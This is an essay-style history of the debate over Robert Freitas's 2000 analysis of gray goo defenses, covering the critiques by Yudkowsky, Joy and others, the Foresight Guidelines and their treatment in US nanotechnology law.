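Freitas proposed filtering replicators out of the air with a mesh of carbon nanotube fibers one nanometer thick, with holes 460 nanometers wide. Defenders at a million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kilograms of nanorobots that cannot copy themselves. Each nanorobot would carry a piece of the mesh about a tenth of a millimeter across. The nanorobots would rise above the dust and spread their pieces, which together would cover the planet. They would then use solar power to drive the mesh down through the air at 10 centimeters a second, sweeping the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours.

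Even with 14 hours of warning from the dust monitors and an instant launch, the net would not finish its sweep before the aerovores made the sky fully opaque. Allowing for nighttime would not help much, because both the net and the aerovores run on sunlight.

Freitas claimed only that, after full opacity, the defenders could quickly catch up with a population that no longer grew exponentially. By his numbers, this narrowly works. If the net started its sweep at 1 percent dimming, the aerovores would build enough copies to cover the sky about 27 more times before it finished. He calculated that the mesh, folded into sacks, could in theory hold enough aerovores to cover the sky about 28 times. The biosphere could survive a few days with little sunlight.

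The greater difficulty is that any machine the net misses ends up in clear, sunlit air, where growth is exponential again. An aerovore population can multiply about 40 trillion times in 24 hours, so a net that missed one machine in 40 trillion would leave the sky full again a day later. Freitas accepted that defenders might need several sweeps. He also listed places the net would not reach. At 1 percent opacity, each person's lungs would hold about 10,000 aerovores and the world's insects would hold about 10 million billion. Any survivor that got back into the air could restart the two-day process.

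Freitas briefly mentioned a much better version, with 10,000 times as much mesh and a hundredth of the airflow speed, that could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes using the same power. The aerovores would grow by only about 40 percent between passes, so catching a third of them each time would be enough to shrink their population. However, the mesh alone would weigh 44 million tonnes and would have to be in place before the attack.

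Yudkowsky doubted that military replicators would wait to be "swept up into neat little nets". The tougher aerovore in the table could pass straight through the net, since it is about 340 nanometers across and the holes are 460 nanometers. A finer mesh that could stop it would need about a third more fiber, and the defenders would have to guess the aerovore's size in advance.

### Attacks meant only to destroy

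An attacker who wants to kill living things does not need to turn them into machines. Freitas thought the best strategy would have two phases. In the build phase, seed replicators scattered near the target would copy themselves from local material as stealthily as possible. In the destroy phase, they would stop copying and only kill.

Freitas argued that defenders have three advantages during the build phase: preparation, efficiency and leverage. Preparation means that they can make and position overwhelming numbers of machines beforehand. Efficiency means that defensive machines only have to fight, while the attackers must also copy themselves and either hide or fight back. Leverage means that destroying something is easier than building it, as when one small missile sinks a large ship. He conceded that only preparation remains fully effective once the killing starts. Leverage then favors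 the attacker, because an animal or a tree is also easier to destroy than to build.

He also gave a condition for holding a growing population steady:

M_defenders ≥ (t_destroy / τ) × M_attackers

Here t_destroy is the time a defensive machine needs to find and disable one attacker. If that takes 10 seconds and the attackers' replication time τ is 100 seconds, the defenders need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. Freitas expected t_destroy to be much shorter than τ in most cases. But t_destroy includes the time spent searching, which is longest while the attackers are few, when defenders would most like to catch them.

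Freitas's solution was to station inspection nanorobots everywhere in advance. He estimated that the world contains about 3 × 10²⁶ eukaryotic cells, which make up animals, plants and fungi. At 100 seconds per cell, 10²¹ nanorobots could inspect every cell about once a year. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic meters and use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1 percent of the power humans generated at the time.

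One visit a year can be useful because even a small infestation contains many machines that an inspector could find. A milligram of attackers in a 30-meter redwood is about a hundred million machines, and Freitas estimated that an inspector would find one of them within about a tenth of a second. The scheme does not cover soil, rock, open water or bacteria, which he took to be half of all living matter. An attacker could complete the build phase in any of these.

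For the human body, Freitas proposed a faster patrol that would check every cell daily. He calculated that about five trillion machines, weighing some 42 grams in total, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. If monitors could detect a milligram of machines, an attacker who stayed below that limit would need about 60 years to kill someone. This estimate assumes that the machines must destroy a tenth of the body, but a milligram of a strong nerve poison can kill without destroying any noticeable amount of tissue.

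### Could the defense win?

Finney thought Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defense as the easy part. He also noticed that the defenders could inspect every cell on the planet, while the attackers could not even match the energy efficiency of green plants. He ranked such inspection "among the most sophisticated nanotech applications imaginable" and wrote that gray goo could have destroyed the world ten times over long before anyone built such a system. Yudkowsky agreed entirely on this point.

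Bradbury replied that the paper assumed roughly equal technology on both sides, though it perhaps did not discuss this well. Defense would start with monitoring heat and gases, which existing instruments could already do, and would grow more complex as nanotechnology advanced. He challenged critics to explain how attackers could hide from defenders of equal skill, since turning living matter into machinery changes the light it reflects and emits. This answer is reasonable for the early years, but it does not justify the paper's own comparison, in which cell inspectors face crude replicators. Bradbury granted that immature and mature nanotechnology needed separate studies.

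Finney also found it ironic that Freitas had reversed the usual argument, in which the attacker can destroy freely while the defender has something to preserve. Bradbury answered that a replicator also has to preserve its own working parts. Disrupting a machine built atom by atom takes far less energy than building it, and he suggested beams of neutrons as a weapon. The machines might survive a hurricane, he wrote, but would "drop like flies" in a lightning strike. Neutrons also kill the plants and animals around the target, but Bradbury accepted such losses and compared them to the damage that the immune system does to healthy tissue every day while fighting infection.

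The comparison with immunity is only partly reassuring, because immune cells multiply when they meet an invader, whereas Freitas wanted defenders that ideally could not copy themselves. According to the essay *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, a nanotechnological immune system would eventually have to replicate to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Freitas's attackers were too passive. He asked why replicators couldn't detect the inspectors in the body and hide, if the inspectors could detect them. He compared the analysis to judging the Internet secure because a computer's circuits reliably reject wrong passwords. People fail to protect their computers even though they can read every byte of memory, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better in the physical world. The redwood estimate is open to this objection because it depends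 on the attackers staying where they are and remaining recognizable for the 100 seconds an inspection takes.

Bill Joy, who had already warned that a shield might attack what it was meant to protect, thought the idea was hopeless. In *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), he told Casey Walker that nuclear offense has the advantage because defense has to be perfect. Protection against engineered viruses, he said, would likewise require a perfect immune system, able to handle unknown as well as known threats, and he called that impossible. In another response that year, which Freitas quotes in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), Joy called a shield against global ecophagy "outlandishly dangerous" and said he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

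Freitas answered that a ban on research would fail and would mostly slow the responsible groups who might build defenses, so anyone who then deployed an offensive system would meet no resistance. Freitas and Merkle had made the same argument in 2004. Both texts reprinted a warning from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, that cleaning up even one outbreak could be very expensive and might severely disrupt the area. The Center was especially concerned about the air and the sea.

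This is a good reason to develop defenses, but Joy objected to deploying them. Isolated mistakes would probably do little harm. If the daily patrol wrongly destroyed one cell in every million it inspected, a person would lose about 100 million cells a day, far fewer than the body already replaces. A fault shared by the whole fleet would be much more serious, and so would a break-in of the kind Yudkowsky described. Anyone who took control of the inspectors could skip the build phase, because the machines would already be in place.

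## The policy proposals and the shift from accident to deliberate construction

Freitas ended his paper with three recommendations. The first was an immediate international moratorium on "all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". He defined artificial life narrowly as "autonomous foraging replicators", or machines that run themselves, find their own food and make copies of themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He also exempted purely biological work because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already had guidelines for it, and he thought researchers around the world tacitly accepted them.

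His second recommendation was continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface from geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator. The satellites would track the amount of living matter and detect any fast-growing artificial hot spot for investigators to examine. Freitas suggested extending programs such as NASA's Earth Observing System, so the work could begin without nanotechnology.

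A rough calculation suggests that satellites could detect the heat more easily than they could identify its source. Suppose one pixel in a satellite image covers a square of land four kilometers on a side. If the ground sheds extra heat only by radiation, warming that square by 1°C takes about 90 megawatts, which is the output of 90 kilograms of Freitas's 100-second replicators. But a brush fire burning five kilograms of dry wood a second gives off about as much. Clouds also block infrared light, and satellites above the equator cannot see the poles.

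Third, Freitas wanted a long-term research program on defenses. Researchers would simulate attacks, study measures and countermeasures, design fast global monitoring systems and work out how defensive machines could tell friend from foe. They would design the defensive nanorobots last. He also proposed a long-term effort to look for replicators on the spot by tracking greenhouse gases, photographing the surface at many wavelengths and counting nanorobots in samples from land, sea and air. The effort would grow only as the technology advanced. This partly answers Finney's complaint that inspecting the whole planet would require the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, since the early steps require none.

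### A narrow ban or a broad one

Freitas's moratorium was far narrower than Joy's relinquishment, which would have limited the pursuit of knowledge in several fields. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and Francis Fukuyama, a member of the President's bioethics commission, joined Joy in calling for a moratorium on the new technology. Freitas's moratorium would have stopped almost nothing that anyone could do in 2000. A company such as Zyvex, his employer, could still have built assemblers, and even replicators, as long as the machines could not forage. An inspector would have to find out what materials a machine could consume as well as whether it could copy itself.

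Yudkowsky objected even to this. In a mailing-list message of 14 May 2000, he asked why nanotechnologists should call attention to themselves and risk a media uproar and "a ban on all nanotechnology". He also expected other weapons to come first, starting with diamondoid fighter jets and followed by mass launches of nuclear weapons grown in vats. By the time global ecophagy became a real threat, he thought, people would have been alarmed about the jets for a year and moratoriums would be everywhere. So even if Freitas was right in every detail, Yudkowsky wrote, it would not follow that there was a safe path to nanotechnology.

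Yudkowsky thought voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute, announced in a serious tone, would be enough for now. They would probably do little in the arms race he expected, because a government building warheads in vats has no reason to follow a private institute's advice.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The Foresight Institute already had such guidelines in draft. It had held a workshop with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and Drexler and Merkle took part. Freitas later reviewed the draft critically. Joy had called for giving up the technology, but Foresight invited him to a session on the draft in May 2000, and his suggestions helped improve it. One was that developers should have to carry insurance. Foresight put the *Foresight Guidelines* online for open review in June 2000.

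The most important rule in the Guidelines is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Guidelines list several ways to design a machine that meets this rule.

One proposal is to broadcast the instructions for replication. Drexler's replicator in the bottle carried its own instructions on a tape, so an escaped copy could still build another. In a broadcast design, a computer outside the machines sends the instructions, and a machine that drifts out of range stops copying itself.

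Another is to make the machine depend on an artificial "vitamin", a substance that it cannot make and that does not exist in nature. The operators can then limit the number of copies by limiting the supply.

Some machines might still need to carry a complete blueprint. The Guidelines call for encrypting it so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy would then not work at all, which would prevent the slightly altered but working copies that could be the first step in evolution. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved encryption to stop viruses from hijacking them. He also thought the Guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA.

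These measures protect well against escape and mutation, but they don't stop a designer from leaving them out. Anyone who wants a replicator that forages has to remove its dependence on a supplied vitamin and on instructions broadcast from outside. Foresight mainly proposed denying rule-breakers access to patents, technology and markets where possible. It hoped that later versions of its guidelines would be specific enough to enforce by law, with random inspections and stiff penalties.

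The Guidelines group did not endorse a treaty. It saw reasonable arguments on both sides but warned that if a ban were 99.99 percent effective, the remaining 0.01 percent would develop and deploy the technology. This objection applies to Joy's relinquishment and, with less force, to Freitas's moratorium, because countries that obeyed a ban on foraging machines would give up very little, and Freitas wanted surveillance and defenses in place for those that cheated.

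Zyvex was the first company to support the Guidelines. Its head, James Von Ehr, wanted agencies that fund advanced nanotechnology, even military agencies, to require a pledge to follow the Guidelines.

### What reached US law

Foresight had more influence in Washington than its supporters realized. In April 2003 its president, Christine Peterson, testified before the House Science Committee, as did Ray Kurzweil, who sat on Zyvex's board. Both later advised on the wording of amendments to a nanotechnology bill, and one amendment drew on the Guidelines. The bill, which the House passed on 7 May, called for a study, within six years, of whether the country needed standards for "safe nanotechnology", including those for self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments and defenses.

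Freitas and Merkle wrote that the final law dropped this study and called only for one on molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without a machine to place them, as water molecules do when they form ice crystals. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had taken part in the Monterey workshop. He complained that self-assembling devices already existed, so such a narrow study would be like asking whether computer chips were feasible.

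But the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) orders both studies. Section 5(b) orders the self-assembly study, and section 5(c) orders a study of the need for standards, guidelines or strategies for "responsible development". Self-replicating machines and their release are still the first two items on the list in section 5(c), which also includes defensive technologies. Congress had replaced "safe" with "responsible", dropped an item on the distribution of molecular manufacturing and brought the deadline forward to June 2005. Freitas and Merkle apparently overlooked section 5(c).

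The subject changed later, when a committee carried out the work. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats both orders in full, but the council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains that the committee's analysis of responsible development "focused on current EHS research", meaning research on the environment, health and safety. The committee discussed, for example, experiments in which carbon nanotubes had toxic effects in the lungs of mice and rats, and it called for more work on the exposure of laboratory and factory staff. This priority was reasonable because people were already handling these materials, but it left little room to discuss machines that nobody could build.

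The National Research Council committee considered self-assembly and also the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision, so it avoided the narrow reading Reynolds had feared. It found that self-assembly was already good enough for materials and for simple devices such as medical sensors. But simple self-assembly cannot correct its own errors, so the chance of a fatal flaw rises with the number of parts. For example, a replicator of 70 million atoms would contain about 70 mistakes if its builder misplaced one atom in a million.

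The committee concluded that the achievable error rates, speed and energy efficiency of more advanced systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Freitas's calculations depended on assumptions about speed and efficiency. The committee compared the theoretical case for molecular manufacturing, which it did not call unsound, to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space within a lifetime, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

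### Factories instead of free-roaming replicators

Drexler's 1986 warning was about accidents. By 2000 Freitas considered a pure accident highly unlikely, because a machine able to eat the whole biosphere would have to meet so many demanding specifications. He thought such a machine could emerge only from a long and purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments to create general-purpose artificial life, perhaps with genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary designs and select the best. The people running such experiments might intend no harm, so his argument still allowed for a replicator that escaped its makers' control.

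Nanofactories would make products without free-roaming replicators. A nanofactory is a fixed machine, small enough to fit on a desk, in which rows of tiny fabricators make parts and larger machines join them into products. Merkle described a scheme of this kind, called convergent assembly, in 1997. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) argued that a self-contained, centrally controlled and fairly large factory would not be inherently dangerous.

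Their organization, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, also explained how far such a factory is from gray goo. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, the Center listed five capabilities that a gray goo machine would have to combine in one small package:

- the ability to travel through the environment
- a thin shell that keeps out ultraviolet light and stray chemicals
- a complete set of blueprints, with a computer to read them
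- a metabolism that breaks down random chemicals into simple feedstock
- the ability to turn that feedstock into more machines

The fabricators in a nanofactory have only the last of these, and they are inert if removed or unplugged. Combining all five would take substantial engineering. The metabolism may be the hardest part, and a manufacturer who can buy purified chemicals has no reason to develop it.

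In June 2004, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that highly productive factories do not require autonomous self-replicating machines. They wrote that engineers could build such machines, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive". Drexler granted at the time that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, but pointed out that nobody could make them with existing tools.

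The Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented this as good news, but Phoenix and Drexler had also said that weapons were a greater danger. They thought weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, so they wanted people to consider the risk in the context of military competition and arms control. Yudkowsky had made much the same point four years earlier.

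A desktop factory can still increase production very quickly, which helps to explain their concern. Drexler had calculated in 1992 that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass of products in about 1,000 seconds. If those products were more factories and the owner could supply enough chemicals and power, one factory could become about a thousand after ten doublings, in less than three hours. The owner could then switch all of them to making weapons.

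The argument answers the original fear of an accident, because a nanofactory that depends on purified chemicals and a power cord could not consume a forest. But the Center also wrote that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point". That claim is too strong, because someone who built a foraging replicator on purpose could still release it by accident. The Center itself worried that irresponsible hobbyists might release many modified versions of goo, as amateurs already did with computer viruses.

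The argument about motive is weaker than the one about accidents. The Center saw almost no military or commercial value in gray goo and only limited value to terrorists, though it thought someone might use it for blackmail. This should greatly reduce the number of people who try to build it, but not to zero, and Joy's original fear was that a single person might be enough. Nanofactories could also make the attempt easier, because one flexible enough to build most things could presumably build the parts of a replicator, unless its makers found a way to prevent this.

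### Did Freitas change Drexler's mind?

In their 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments "can and should" prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Freitas claimed some credit for this policy in 2006, commenting that they had "partially echoed" his own proposal. Phoenix had read Freitas's 2000 paper, since he commented on a draft. But the resemblance does not show that Freitas influenced the policy, because Drexler had helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, which contain a similar rule, more than a year before Freitas's paper appeared.

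Freitas deserves even less credit for the technical change. The case for nanofactories depends on how engineers would choose to make things, not on his heat limit or dispersal times. Merkle's 1997 scheme also came before the paper. Freitas himself cited Drexler's 1992 book, *Nanosystems*, for the point that molecular manufacturing can deliver its benefits without machines that actually replicate.

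### What Freitas accepted and what he added

In 2006 Freitas agreed that manufacturers did not need free-roaming replicators and could make their systems inherently safe by restricting what the machines consumed, how they moved and who controlled them. He also considered accidents a less serious problem than abuse. But he pointed out that calling these replicators undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary "does not imply that they cannot be built, or that nobody will build them".

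He therefore still wanted a ban, which he now described as a legal prohibition with national and international penalties. Safer kinds of molecular manufacturing would face lighter rules. He compared this to explosives regulation, under which anyone can buy a highway flare, most American states allow only licensed professionals to buy the larger fireworks, and treaties restrict nuclear weapons to a few nations. To deal with people who broke the law, he again proposed monitoring and defenses positioned in advance.

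Freitas expected the response to an accident to work like firefighting, with tools ranging from kitchen extinguishers to fleets of air tankers. He also noted that people have lived with replicators such as crops, livestock and yeast for thousands of years, and that bacteria have made human insulin since 1982. These comparisons are only moderately comforting. Firefighters learned from many small fires, while the defenders against gray goo might have practiced only in simulations. Freitas conceded in passing that invasive species can do severe damage before the biosphere adapts to them.

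His argument against a broad ban relied partly on Reynolds, who blamed an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later falling on London "rather than the other way around". A single law is a weak explanation for the outcome of an arms race seventy years later. But by then even Joy had moved some way toward Freitas's position. In late 2003 he told *Wired* that the technologies would not stop themselves, so people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

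The debate has had little effect on policy since then. In October 2004 the Foresight Institute revised its Guidelines to favor factories, whose machines, it said, would stop working if removed, like a light bulb pulled from its socket. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006), the version it still posts as current, is labeled a draft. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, so the machines Freitas wanted to ban remain hypothetical.
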